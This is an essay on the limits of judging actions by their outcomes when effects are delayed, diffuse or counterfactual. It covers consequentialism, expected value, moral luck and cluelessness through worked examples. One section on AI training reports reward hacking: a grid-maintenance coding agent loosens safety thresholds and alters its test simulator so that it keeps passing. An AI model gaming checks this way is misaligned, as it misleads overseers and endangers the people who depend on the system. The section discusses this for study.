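# Delayed and unobservable consequences as a limit on judging actions by their outcomes

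## What an outcome-based moral test is, and which outcomes it cannot see

Under an outcome-based moral test, an action passes or fails because of its effects. Under a process-based test, it passes or fails because of how someone chose it or carried it out, such as the rules they kept, the care they took and their reasoning. A hospital uses an outcome-based test when it judges a surgeon by how many of her patients survive, and a process-based test when it judges her by whether she read the chart and followed the accepted procedure. Most institutions use both kinds of test to some degree.

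People rely on process when results are slow to arrive or never will. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the AI research organisation Ought, gives several examples. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its component modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals reflect the earth's magnetic field at the time. Nobody can observe the toolmakers to confirm the date, so confidence in it depends on the method.

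The moral theory closest to the outcome-based test is consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences, and not on the nature of the act or anything that happened before it. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong because of how it affects people afterwards, and the fact that someone promised does not count in itself. The classic version, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, adds that an act is right only if the total good it brings to everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than it would be for any other act open to the agent.

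The sum of an action's consequences has no end date and includes everyone affected, so no one could ever complete it. Consequentialists usually reply that they are offering a criterion of rightness, not a method for making decisions. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, though no golfer calculates forces before a shot. This reply may well succeed in defending the theory, but it is less useful to someone who has to judge actions, because judgments need evidence and a criterion that nobody can check doesn't provide any.

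An outcome-based test is also broader than consequentialism. Someone has to choose which outcomes count, and they can choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, which is absurd but still based only on consequences. A review that counts only money is likewise based on a single kind of consequence.

### False passes and false fails

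A perfect test would approve every good action and nothing else. A false pass is a bad action that the test approves, and a false fail is a good action that it rejects. Eliminating only one of these errors is easy and worthless, because a test can avoid every false fail by approving everything, or every false pass by rejecting everything. So the claim that a test catches every bad action means little unless we also know how many good actions it rejects.

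An outcome-based test can wrongly reject an action because of bad luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to go home and buys her a bus ticket, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Judged by its result, Alice's action fails the test. Most people would call that a mistake, but a consequentialist who judges actions by their actual rather than expected consequences would accept that the action was wrong and say that Alice is not to blame.

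*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates a false pass with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. He sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air. This outcome scores well on distance, the only measure he entered. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

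The device also has a regret button, and it steers away from any future in which the owner presses it. But a burning beam crushes him before he can press it. Judging a policy by counting complaints has the same problem, since the count is zero both when people are content and when they cannot complain.

The mother's death was easy to observe, but the owner had left it out of the measure. One can partly fix this by adding each omitted effect as it turns up, although Yudkowsky argues that the additions would not end until they amounted to an entire human morality. Effects that nobody observes are a worse problem, because nobody learns that the measure omits them.

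A moral test that correctly judges actions whose merit is already known may still misjudge others. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky retells a story that he says may or may not be fact. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted 100 more photographs without an error, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

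Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates that for any finite set of examples, many different rules give the same answers on all of them but different answers on other cases. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them into two classes.

The actions whose merit people already know are mostly ones whose effects came quickly and visibly. A moral test that ignored slow and hidden harm altogether could therefore match every known case, much as the network matched every photograph taken in the right weather.

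### Three ways an outcome goes missing

An action may be judged before its effects occur. Suppose a contractor builds a bridge with poor steel, and it collapses thirty years later. Everybody notices the collapse, and engineers can trace it to the steel. An inspection in the bridge's first year misses the collapse only because the follow-up period, the time between an action and the judgment of its effects, is too short.

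An effect may also be spread so thinly across many people that nobody notices it. Suppose a bank rounds every customer's balance down by a fraction of a cent, just once. The whole loss is immediate and appears in the bank's books. But no customer feels it, so a test that depends on someone noticing, such as a survey or a tally of complaints, would miss it.

An action's effect may also be the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. Suppose a safety inspector makes a factory replace a valve that would have caused an explosion. The good she did was to prevent the explosion, which nobody can observe because it never happened. Someone who goes only by recorded events sees the price of a valve and a lost shift, finds no benefit to weigh against them, and wrongly judges the action to be bad. Harm can be hidden in the same way.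 When an official blocks a useful drug, the patients who die without it die of an illness they already had, so their deaths look like the ordinary course of the disease.

Of the three cases, waiting helps only with the bridge. After ten years, each bank customer has still lost a fraction of a cent and still has not noticed, but adding up the accounts would have exposed the loss on the first evening. Waiting makes the valve case harder to judge, because each change in the factory's staff, machines and output makes it more difficult to reconstruct what the old valve would have done.

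Consequentialists cannot ignore counterfactuals, because consequentialism compares an act's outcomes with those of the other acts open to the agent. Since a person can perform only one of several incompatible acts, at least one side of the comparison is always unobserved.

Narrowing what counts as a consequence might shrink the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers borrowing the legal notion of proximate cause, under which a later voluntary act or a coincidence breaks the chain. Suppose I give a friend steak knives, and their pattern happens to stir a memory that enrages her so much that she stabs her husband to death. The killing is then a consequence of her act, not of my gift. The entry identifies nobody who has developed this view, which departs from the traditional one that counts everything for which the act was a necessary condition. The narrower definition would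 spare a judge from tracing many remote and freakish effects, but the harm from the bridge would still count, because bad steel causes it without a stranger's choice in between. Thin effects would also remain as hard to notice as before.

### An invented example: the water pipes

All three difficulties can occur in a single decision. In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people fits a cheaper lining to its water pipes and immediately saves $2 million. The lining raises each resident's lifetime risk of a disease from 1.00% to 1.05%, and the cases appear 20 to 40 years later.

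Suppose the town conducts an outcome-based review after one year, judging the decision by what the lining has done so far. The lining has saved $2 million and made nobody ill, since the earliest case is still nineteen years away, so the town approves the decision. It would have done the same if the lining were far more dangerous, as long as the cases still took twenty years to appear. The approval is therefore no evidence about the disease.

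Reviewers could count cases of the disease after forty years, but they could not tell which ones the new lining had caused, because people also got the disease under the old lining. A doctor treating a patient sees a familiar illness, and nothing about it shows whether the lining was responsible. A resident cannot feel her lifetime risk rise from 1.00% to 1.05%; she finds out only whether she falls ill. The reviewers would need to know how many cases the same town would have had over the same years with the old lining, which no one can observe.

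The one-year verdict is a false pass if the illness outweighs the $2 million, but the one-year review contains no figure for the illness. A process-based test could at least start on the day of the purchase, by asking whether the town had looked into the lining's effects on health, because the evidence for an answer exists by then. That evidence does not show whether anyone will fall ill, since careful decisions sometimes turn out badly and careless ones sometimes turn out well.

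### Scores in AI training

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, faces this problem because developers train many systems to increase a score. An effect that doesn't change the score doesn't shape the system, however serious it is. If a developer used the town's one-year review as the score, training would push a system towards cheap linings. Like a human reviewer's false pass, a false pass in training misjudges one decision, but it also makes the system more likely to make similar ones.

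Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use moral vocabulary to classify training objectives. They call an objective consequentialist if it assigns a number to each outcome regardless of how the outcome came about, and deontological if it evaluates actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate what humans do. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the system's freedom to choose its method is also the source of the danger.

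Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. It then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a training signal through behaviour its designers did not want. They compare it to recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests on their own code to improve benchmark results.

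An agent acting at random would have done the grid little harm, because getting a code change accepted takes competence. The paper's theorems generalise this. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the score contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designer wants. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required would still be impractical for the coding agent.

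In that example, an outcome is a sequence of things the agent observes: prompts, incoming data, logs. The theorems therefore concern a score that misjudges recorded observations, and an illness that never appears in a log is an additional problem. According to Ought, such gaps are widest for tasks such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades or choosing a policy, where gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". The data is easy to gather for tasks such as keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations. Developers who train on outcomes will therefore find it easier to build systems for tasks whose results appear within thirty minutes than for those whose results take thirty years.

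## Decide what is being judged: the results, the prospects or the decision

A reviewer who plans to wait for results has already assumed that she should judge the results. For the town that fitted a cheap lining to its water pipes, she could ask how the lining affected residents, including every case of disease it caused. She could ask how good its effects were likely to be, given the evidence the town had when it bought the lining. Or she could ask whether the officials who bought it deserve praise or blame. The answers can differ, and delay interferes with each in a different way.

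An outcome-based test should cover both actual and likely effects. Praise and blame depend on how the officials made the decision, so they call for a process-based test.

### Better in fact and better in prospect

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, defines two ways of comparing acts by their consequences. An act is objectively better than an alternative if and only if its consequences are better. It is subjectively better if and only if the expected value of its consequences is higher. To find an act's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

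$$EV(a)=\sum_i \Pr(O_i\mid a)\,V(O_i)$$

Here $a$ is the act, $O_i$ is one of its possible outcomes, $V(O_i)$ is the value of that outcome, and $\Pr(O_i\mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if someone performs the act.

The objective comparison covers everything that follows from the act, for all time. The subjective one uses the agent's own degrees of confidence when she decides or, in a variant that Greaves allows, the probabilities that her evidence supports. "Subjective" therefore doesn't mean "a matter of taste". Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, similarly distinguishes objective from subjective rightness, and makes the subjective kind depend on what the agent ought to believe. If I have every reason to think that my act will save your life, but it kills you, I have acted rightly in the subjective sense and wrongly in the objective one.

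### Jackson's drug case

Much of the debate concerns an example from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which. Jackson supposes only that drug A is very likely to work, but treating this as certain simplifies the arithmetic. Let the partial cure be worth 80, the full cure 100 and John's death −1,000.

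| Jill prescribes | If B is the cure (probability ½) | If C is the cure (probability ½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

According to *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013), almost everyone who discusses such cases agrees that Jill should prescribe A. Yet Jill knows at the time that A has no chance of being objectively best, while B and C each have an even chance. Whichever of them is the cure would do 20 points better than A.

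The point does not depend on a huge penalty for death. In Parfit's version, floodwater is rising on ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, and they are equally likely to be in either. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and nobody if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two gates saves five men on average, so Parfit says we ought to close the third, although one man is then certain to die whom another choice would have saved.

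Suppose two doctors face Jill's choice. The careful one prescribes A and scores 80. The other gambles on B, which happens to be the cure, and scores 100. A reviewer who compares the recorded results will rank the gambler higher. The reviewer is right about which patient did better, so her ranking is an error only if she meant to judge something other than results.

### What repetition repairs

Luck tends to even out over many patients. Suppose each doctor treats ten, with an independent, even chance each time as to which drug kills. The careful doctor scores 800. The gambler can beat that only by curing all ten, since nine cures and one death come to −100. The chance of ten cures is 1 in 1,024. Over a thousand patients, the gambler's average will almost certainly be close to −450. So if reviewers see every result, a long enough record will rank the two policies by expected value.

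The chances have to be independent, though. If drug B either cures everyone with this complaint or kills them all, a doctor who prescribes it a thousand times has really gambled only once. She could stop after the first death if she saw it in time. The town with the pipes is in a similar position, since all 100,000 residents drink water that has touched the same lining.

Repeating the decision also doesn't reveal results that stay hidden. Suppose instead that both B and C clear the skin within a week, but the deadly one kills the patient twenty years later. At a one-year review, every gamble has scored 100 and every careful prescription 80. A reviewer who sees one patient on each side might attribute the difference to luck, but seeing a thousand on each side would make her more confident in the wrong ranking.

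Seeing a few of the deaths would help a great deal. Suppose reviewers eventually detect a fraction $f$ of them and record the other victims as cured. In the long run the gambler's average recorded score is

$$\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12\big[-1000f+100(1-f)\big]=100-550f.$$

This drops below 80 once $f$ passes about 3.6%. When a harm is this severe, reviewers who detect four of every hundred deaths will still rank the doctors correctly, given enough patients. But if the review ends before the first death, $f$ is zero no matter how many patients there are.

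### The case for judging actual results

Someone who takes actual results as the standard can accept all of this. The lining will harm a certain number of residents, whether or not anyone can count them yet. When the first cases appear in year twenty, people learn something about the purchase that was true from the start. On this view, delay limits only what we know about right and wrong.

This position relies on the usual consequentialist reply that a criterion of rightness need not also be a method for making decisions. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argues that critics who call utilitarianism impractical confuse the two. If a man is drowning, a bystander who sits down to compare the benefits of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help. Calculating is a bad idea here because the man would drown. That is a consequence, so the example gives no reason to think that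 rightness depends on anything other than consequences.

In *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the argument, Bales (1973) adds that a true account of rightness would at least show people what to look for and let them measure how well their rules of thumb work. I think this is the best reason for a reviewer to keep actual results in mind even when she can't observe them. If she replaces them with a safety checklist, she still needs some idea of what it is supposed to achieve.

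Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, takes the separation further by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton argues that this would not refute their theory, because the conditions that make a theory true can differ from those under which people ought to accept it.

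Railton calls the view that people should consciously work out which act is best "subjective consequentialism". This is a view about how to deliberate, whereas one act can be subjectively better than another in Greaves's sense even if nobody deliberates. Railton states his criterion in terms of actual outcomes, but he notes that his main arguments would also work with expected value. The distinction between a criterion for judging acts and a method for choosing them is therefore a reply to one objection to judging acts by their actual results, but not a reason to prefer actual results to expected value.

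One place to look for such a reason is how people talk when they learn more. If Jill finds out that blood type determines which drug cures, she would naturally say that B would have been the right choice, and the remark is useful because next time she can test the patient's blood. Mason also discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Graham. A man has promised to turn on a light at six, and all his evidence indicates that it is not yet six. A friend who knows that it is six tells him that he ought to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, so Graham concludes that obligations depend on the facts and not on the person's evidence.

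Mason is not persuaded, because she takes the friend to be reporting what his own evidence supports. If a knowledgeable colleague walked in and told Jill to prescribe B, Jill would ask what the evidence was rather than call the advice false or simply obey it. This seems a fair reading of the conversation, and it leaves Graham's example roughly neutral between the two standards.

### The case for judging expected value

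Jackson's own argument for expected value is that an ethical theory must give the agent something she can act on, which he calls "a story from the inside". Jill can't follow the instruction to prescribe whichever drug will turn out best, but she can compare expected values of 80 and −450.

Mason supports the same conclusion but thinks this argument for it fails, because agents can be ignorant of expected value too. Adapting an example by Holly Smith, she supposes that Jill has three treatments. One will most likely make the patient lose a foot. Of the other two, one will cure him and one will kill him. A more reasonable doctor could work out which treatment is best on the evidence. Jill knows that it is one of the two dangerous ones but can't work out which, so she should not gamble on either. If expected value means what a reasonable person would calculate, Jill can't use it to guide her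 choice, just as she couldn't use actual results in the earlier case.

Mason argues that risk is part of what makes an act right or wrong. If Jill gives John drug B, she exposes him to an even chance of death, and this counts against her act even if he lives. John runs the risk as soon as he takes the drug, so a reviewer need not wait twenty years to find out whether Jill imposed it.

She does, however, need the probabilities and the values. Feldman (2006) argues in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that this makes expected value harder to apply than actual value. One must know the alternatives, their total consequences until the end of time and the value of those consequences to find the act with the best actual results. Finding the act with the highest expected value requires knowing every possible outcome of every alternative, with its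 value and probability.

Feldman takes Jill through the procedure. She would start by listing her options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and different doses and combinations bring her options to well over a million. For each option she would list the possible outcomes, each of which is a whole way the world might go. In one of them, a painkiller makes her patient feel so much better that he and his wife conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill would have to assign a value and a probability to that outcome, then do the same for thousands more. Feldman says her patient would be dead before she finished.

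Greaves replies in a footnote that Feldman has set Jill an unnecessary task. To know which of two acts has the higher expected value, she need not know the expected value of either. A pair of scales can show which of two parcels is heavier without showing what either one weighs. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ stand for the expected value of everything that might follow from the two drugs beyond their effect on John's health. Then

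$$EV(A)-EV(B)=(80+R_A)-(-450+R_B)=530+(R_A-R_B).$$

Jill may have no idea how large $R_A$ and $R_B$ are. If her evidence gives her no reason to expect either to be larger, as Greaves argues for unforeseeable effects of this kind, they cancel and A is better by 530.

I think the reply succeeds when the question is whether A was a better choice than B. It helps less if someone wants to show that A was the best of a million options, since she would have to make a great many comparisons. Feldman also complains that defenders of expected value use rough estimates when the calculations are too hard, and that defenders of actual value could do the same. They could, but a rough guess at which drug will actually turn out best leads Jill to B or C, while even a crude estimate of expected value leads her to A.

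### Who checks the probabilities?

Even a comparison between two drugs requires an estimate of the chance that B kills. A test could use the agent's own estimate, but then a reckless optimist who sincerely believed that nothing could go wrong would pass. Mason prefers the beliefs and probabilities that a reasonable person would have had in the agent's position. This standard excludes the optimist, but the reviewer must decide what was reasonable.

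Small differences in the estimated risk can change which drug the doctor should prescribe. If B kills with probability $q$ and otherwise cures, its expected value is $100-1{,}100q$, which exceeds A's 80 when $q$ is below about 1.8%. A doctor who puts the risk at 1% can defend B with an expected value of 89. If the evidence really supported 3%, the expected value was 67 and she should have prescribed A. Counting deaths among many patients who take B is the obvious way to investigate, but even with a 3% risk, a hundred patients will all survive about 5% of the time, and if the drug takes twenty years to kill, the count will also take twenty years.

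So a reviewer who uses expected value because she cannot observe the results may still need those results to check the probabilities. Other evidence, such as laboratory studies and the records of similar drugs, may well be enough to show that a figure of one in a million was absurd. It is less likely to distinguish 1% from 3%, and the verdict here depends on that difference.

Feldman discusses a proposal by the philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies that an agent who is unsure of the chances should average over the possibilities, giving more weight to those she finds more credible. A doctor evenly divided between a risk of 1% and a risk of 5% would use 3%. This gives the doctor a number to put into the formula, but a reviewer would still have to ask why the doctor was evenly divided. Feldman doubts that anyone could carry out the full calculation, even if its materials are within everyone's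 reach. He compares it to carving Michelangelo's *David*, which few people could do even with a chisel, a hammer and a block of stone.

### Judging the person who decided

Feldman gives examples to show that someone can be blameworthy for choosing the act with the highest expected value, or blameless for choosing another. In the first, a doctor who has been drinking looks up two treatments in his manuals but keeps getting the sums wrong. He gives up and hands over the first bottle he finds in a drawer of free samples, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected value. In the second, a conscientious doctor checks his calculations twice, but a burst of solar radiation has made his calculator malfunction, and he prescribes the treatment with the lower expected value. The drunk doctor made the better choice on the evidence in the manuals, but most of us would still blame him and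 excuse the conscientious one.

An act and the character behind it can deserve different verdicts even when everyone knows all the facts. In Railton's example, Juan buys a ticket to visit his wife Linda, who lives in another city and seems depressed. He knows the money would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip is wrong by Railton's standard. But if Juan were someone who could have stayed at home, he would be less devoted to Linda and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and he might do less good over his whole life. Railton concludes that Juan may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to do wrong.

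Evidence about how someone made a decision is available immediately, in their notes, their emails and their colleagues' memories. Unlike evidence about slow effects, it deteriorates over time. If a patient dies twenty years after a prescription, the clinic may already have thrown away the file that would show whether the doctor had read the warnings.

### May a verdict change when late results arrive?

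Parfit mentions the claim that Hitler's parents acted wrongly, in the objective sense, when they had a child. The claim sounds absurd because we hear it as blaming them for results they could not have foreseen. What happened later changes our view of the act but not of the parents' innocence. Cases in which the agent was already at fault are harder.

In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on moral luck, Williams's name for cases where our moral judgment of people depends on things outside their control. Nagel compares drivers who have been equally careless about checking their brakes. A child runs into the road in front of one of them, and he kills her. We blame him much more than the others, although none of them controlled where the child ran. Nagel doubts that we can correct this just by ignoring luck, because luck also shapes our temperaments and the situations we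 face, and if we set all of that aside there may be nothing left to judge. Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. Only success as an artist could justify his choice, and he can't know when he leaves whether he will succeed.

Delay makes the problem harder. Suppose two doctors gamble on the drugs that clear the skin in a week, one of which kills after twenty years. One doctor happens to prescribe the cure and the other the poison, and for twenty years both patients are equally well. If the second doctor deserves more blame because her patient dies, it is unclear when she begins to deserve it. She did nothing new on the day of the death and may have died herself by then. But if she deserves it from the day of the prescription, then for twenty years the two doctors deserve different amounts of blame and nobody, including them, can tell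 which deserves more.

I find it more plausible that they are equally to blame from the day they gambled. The death can still change much else, including what the family is owed and what the doctor ought to feel. Williams observed that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something a bystander does not, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. We can agree with Williams without blaming the driver for the death.

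A late result may also give reviewers a reason to reopen the case. An investigation into the death might find a laboratory report that the doctor had read and hidden. The verdict on the doctor should then change because of what she knew when she prescribed the drug, and it should change just as much if the report is found while the patient is still alive. Reviewers who know about the death need to be careful, because hindsight can make a danger look more obvious than it was.

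The table below summarises how delay affects each kind of test, with the careful doctor and the lucky gambler as the example.

| What the test judges | Who does better | When a verdict is possible | How delay interferes | What a late result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual results | The gambler, by 100 to 80 | In full, only after the last effect | Early verdicts are estimates and miss slow harm | It reveals what was true of the act all along |
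| Expected value | The careful doctor, by 80 to −450 | On the day of the decision | Nobody can yet check the probabilities against results | The probabilities used for later decisions, but not the expected value on the original evidence |
| The agent's decision | The careful doctor, who took no needless risk | On the day of the decision | Records disappear and memories fade | Nothing by itself, unless moral luck is real, though it may lead to new evidence of what she knew |

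## Estimate how far unseen effects could overturn the verdict

Waiting twenty years would reveal the effects of Jill's slow-acting drug, but not everything that followed from her prescription. A patient who lives may have children and grandchildren, and everything they do also follows from the prescription. Any review ends before these effects do, so a reviewer who judges the prescription by its total results is assuming that the later effects would not reverse the verdict.

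### Ripples on a pond

Greaves quotes two philosophers who hoped this assumption was safe. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's immediate effects are usually prominent changes in a small area, while its later ones are slight changes spread over a large area. Seventy years later, J. J. C. Smart wrote that remote consequences dwindle to nothing "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Smart seems to have believed this, while Moore was more cautious and mostly insisted that judgments of right and wrong need some such defence.

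Greaves's reply starts with a trivial act, stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach every point on their routes at slightly different times, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child results. Everything this child does differently from the child who would otherwise have existed is then an effect of helping the old lady. Most lives contain many things that matter more than helping someone across a road. The number of changed identities also grows from one generation to the next, instead of fading as ripples do.

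Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, points out that only some of these people need to be historically important, because the changed identities will eventually include theirs. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story from a priest, Max Tremmel. Tremmel's predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, told him that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. A reviewer judging the rescue by its results would have approved of it a week later but condemned it in 1945. Even the 1945 verdict would be provisional, because the war changed who met whom across much of the world, and therefore who exists now.

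More recently, Shiller has defended Moore's suggestion in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, arguing that effects fade if the world contains enough chance events, meaning events that the laws of nature leave open. He imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, but switches to the other whenever a toss goes against that coin's bias. By the hundredth toss, the chance of getting the side the first coin favoured is a little under 51%.

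Shiller applies this to a story by the philosopher James Lenman, whose *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) set off much of this debate. A bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Hitler. Hitler would not have existed without her, but if two thousand years of history work like the coins, sparing her barely changed the chance that the twentieth century would contain some genocidal dictator.

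Shiller's argument depends on chance being real and common. In a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix every event, each act leads to exactly one future, and the futures of two acts can differ enormously. Shiller also allows that some special acts have a lasting influence. His conclusion should reassure someone who compares acts by how likely they are to lead to good and bad futures. It is less reassuring for a reviewer who grades acts by what actually followed, since the woman's descendants did include Hitler.

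### Why unseen effects do not cancel

Good and bad unseen effects can't be relied on to cancel, even when there are many of them. If they did cancel, the verdict would be unchanged however large they were. People who expect this are probably thinking of how luck evens out. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 8 on average, and after 10,000 tosses by about 80. The gap shrinks from 8% to 0.8% of the tosses, but its absolute size grows tenfold, and an act's total consequences depend on the absolute size.

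A running total of this kind is a random walk. Its expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, so Greaves rejects the hope that the effects will cancel out. Some will offset others, but the remainder will tend to grow as more effects accumulate.

One can work out how often the remainder reverses a verdict. Let $v$ be the value of the effects that a reviewer has seen, and suppose there are $n$ unseen effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The unseen effects add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation, a measure of typical size, of $\sqrt n$. When $n$ is large, their sum closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. If $v$ is positive, the total is positive too unless the unseen sum is below $-v$. So the probability that the seen effects have the same sign as the total is about

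$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and an exact tie counts as half a match.

| Number of unseen effects | Chance of the right sign if the seen effect is worth 10 | Chance of the right sign if it is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.4% | 54% |

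Elgin uses the same kind of model in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* to compare two acts. Act A leads by 10 on foreseeable effects, and each act also has 1,000 unforeseen effects. The difference between the acts then involves 2,000 random steps, and the chance that act B is really better is more than 40%. Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than acting at random.

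That is correct about how often A turns out best, but it leaves out the average gain from choosing A, which is still 10 however many unseen effects there are. Similarly, a casino loses nearly half of the even-money bets at its roulette tables but still makes a reliable profit over a year.

Suppose someone performs 400 separate acts, each with a visible benefit of 10 and 10,000 unseen effects. The visible benefits add up to 4,000. There are 4 million unseen effects, so their sum has a standard deviation of 2,000. The chance that the combined total is positive is $\Phi(2)$, or about 98%.

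Each act is still only 54% likely to have done more good than harm, so about 184 of the 400 probably did net harm, and nobody can say which. A reviewer could pass the policy with some confidence, but she would be close to guessing if she had to pass or fail a single act.

### What repetition takes for granted

In Shiller's summary, the philosopher Joanna Burch-Brown defends consequentialism by arguing that we can know something about the typical consequences of a type of action, even when a single action may have massive and unpredictable ones. The 98% figure supports her argument, but it depends on some strong assumptions.

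The estimate assumes that the unseen effects are all the same size. If each act also had a single effect worth +1,000 or −1,000, such as preventing or producing a murderous politician, the chance of a positive total after 400 acts would fall to about 58%. It would take about 40,000 acts to bring it back to 98%. The estimate also assumes that the acts are independent, as the doctors' gambles had to be. If all 400 acts had the same unseen effects, the chance would stay at 54%, the chance for a single act.

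The most important assumption is that each unseen effect is exactly as likely to be good as bad. Suppose the chance of a good one is 49.9%. An unseen effect is then worth −0.002 on average, and 10,000 of them are worth −20, which is twice the size of the visible benefit. After 400 acts, the total is about 98% likely to be negative. With repetition, random variation shrinks relative to the visible benefit, but a shared bias grows as fast as the benefit does. Nobody could detect such a small bias in effects they can't observe, so the statistics alone can't show that a policy is good. Its defender needs some other reason to expect no bias.

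Cowen argues that large visible effects can still guide us. We should stop a suicide bomber from detonating a nuclear device in Manhattan, even though the explosion would change who is born for the rest of history, perhaps for the better. The last column of the table supports him, since with 10,000 unseen effects, a seen effect of 100 gives the right sign far more often than a seen effect of 10. But larger acts may also have larger unseen effects, and if both seen and unseen effects were ten times larger, the chance of getting the sign right would not change. Cowen's second argument avoids this problem. An asteroid might end human history soon, and then the millions of deaths in Manhattan would be enough to show that the bomber should be stopped. If we can estimate nothing about longer futures, even a small chance of a short one should decide in favor of stopping him.

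Someone who judges an act afterwards has one advantage over the person who chose it, because some effects have already occurred. If she could identify and value half of the 10,000 unseen effects, her verdict would have the right sign about 75% of the time instead of 54%. However, Greaves notes that for any realistic evaluation, the vast majority of relevant effects are still in the future.

### Lenman's objection and the principle of indifference

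Lenman concludes that consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory, because it tells us to base our choices on consequences and we are ignorant of most of them. Consequentialists usually reply that we should compare expected values, and that unforeseeable effects make no difference to the comparison.

Greaves defends this reply by pairing up stories. In one, helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century and walking past her does not. In the other, the reverse is true. The evidence favours neither story, so both should have the same probability, $p$. If the dictator would do harm worth $D$, the first story lowers the expected value of helping, relative to walking past, by $pD$, and the second raises it by $pD$, so the two cancel. The same reasoning applies to every other unforeseeable effect, which leaves only the foreseeable ones, those that the evidence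 makes more likely under one option than the other.

This reply requires only that we have no more reason to expect unseen effects to favour one act than the other. They don't have to cancel in fact, and almost certainly won't. The reply therefore holds even if there is a hidden bias, provided that the bias is equally likely to run in either direction. Suppose that the unseen effects of each of the 400 acts are biased by 20, but nobody knows whether the bias is good or bad. The expected gain is still 10 per act. But because the bias is the same for every act, the chance that the whole policy does net good is only about 51%. A reviewer can still approve the policy on its prospects, but can't certify that its results are good overall.

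Lenman objects that the pairing argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, applying the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into red and nine other colours. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the probability depends on how you divide the possibilities.

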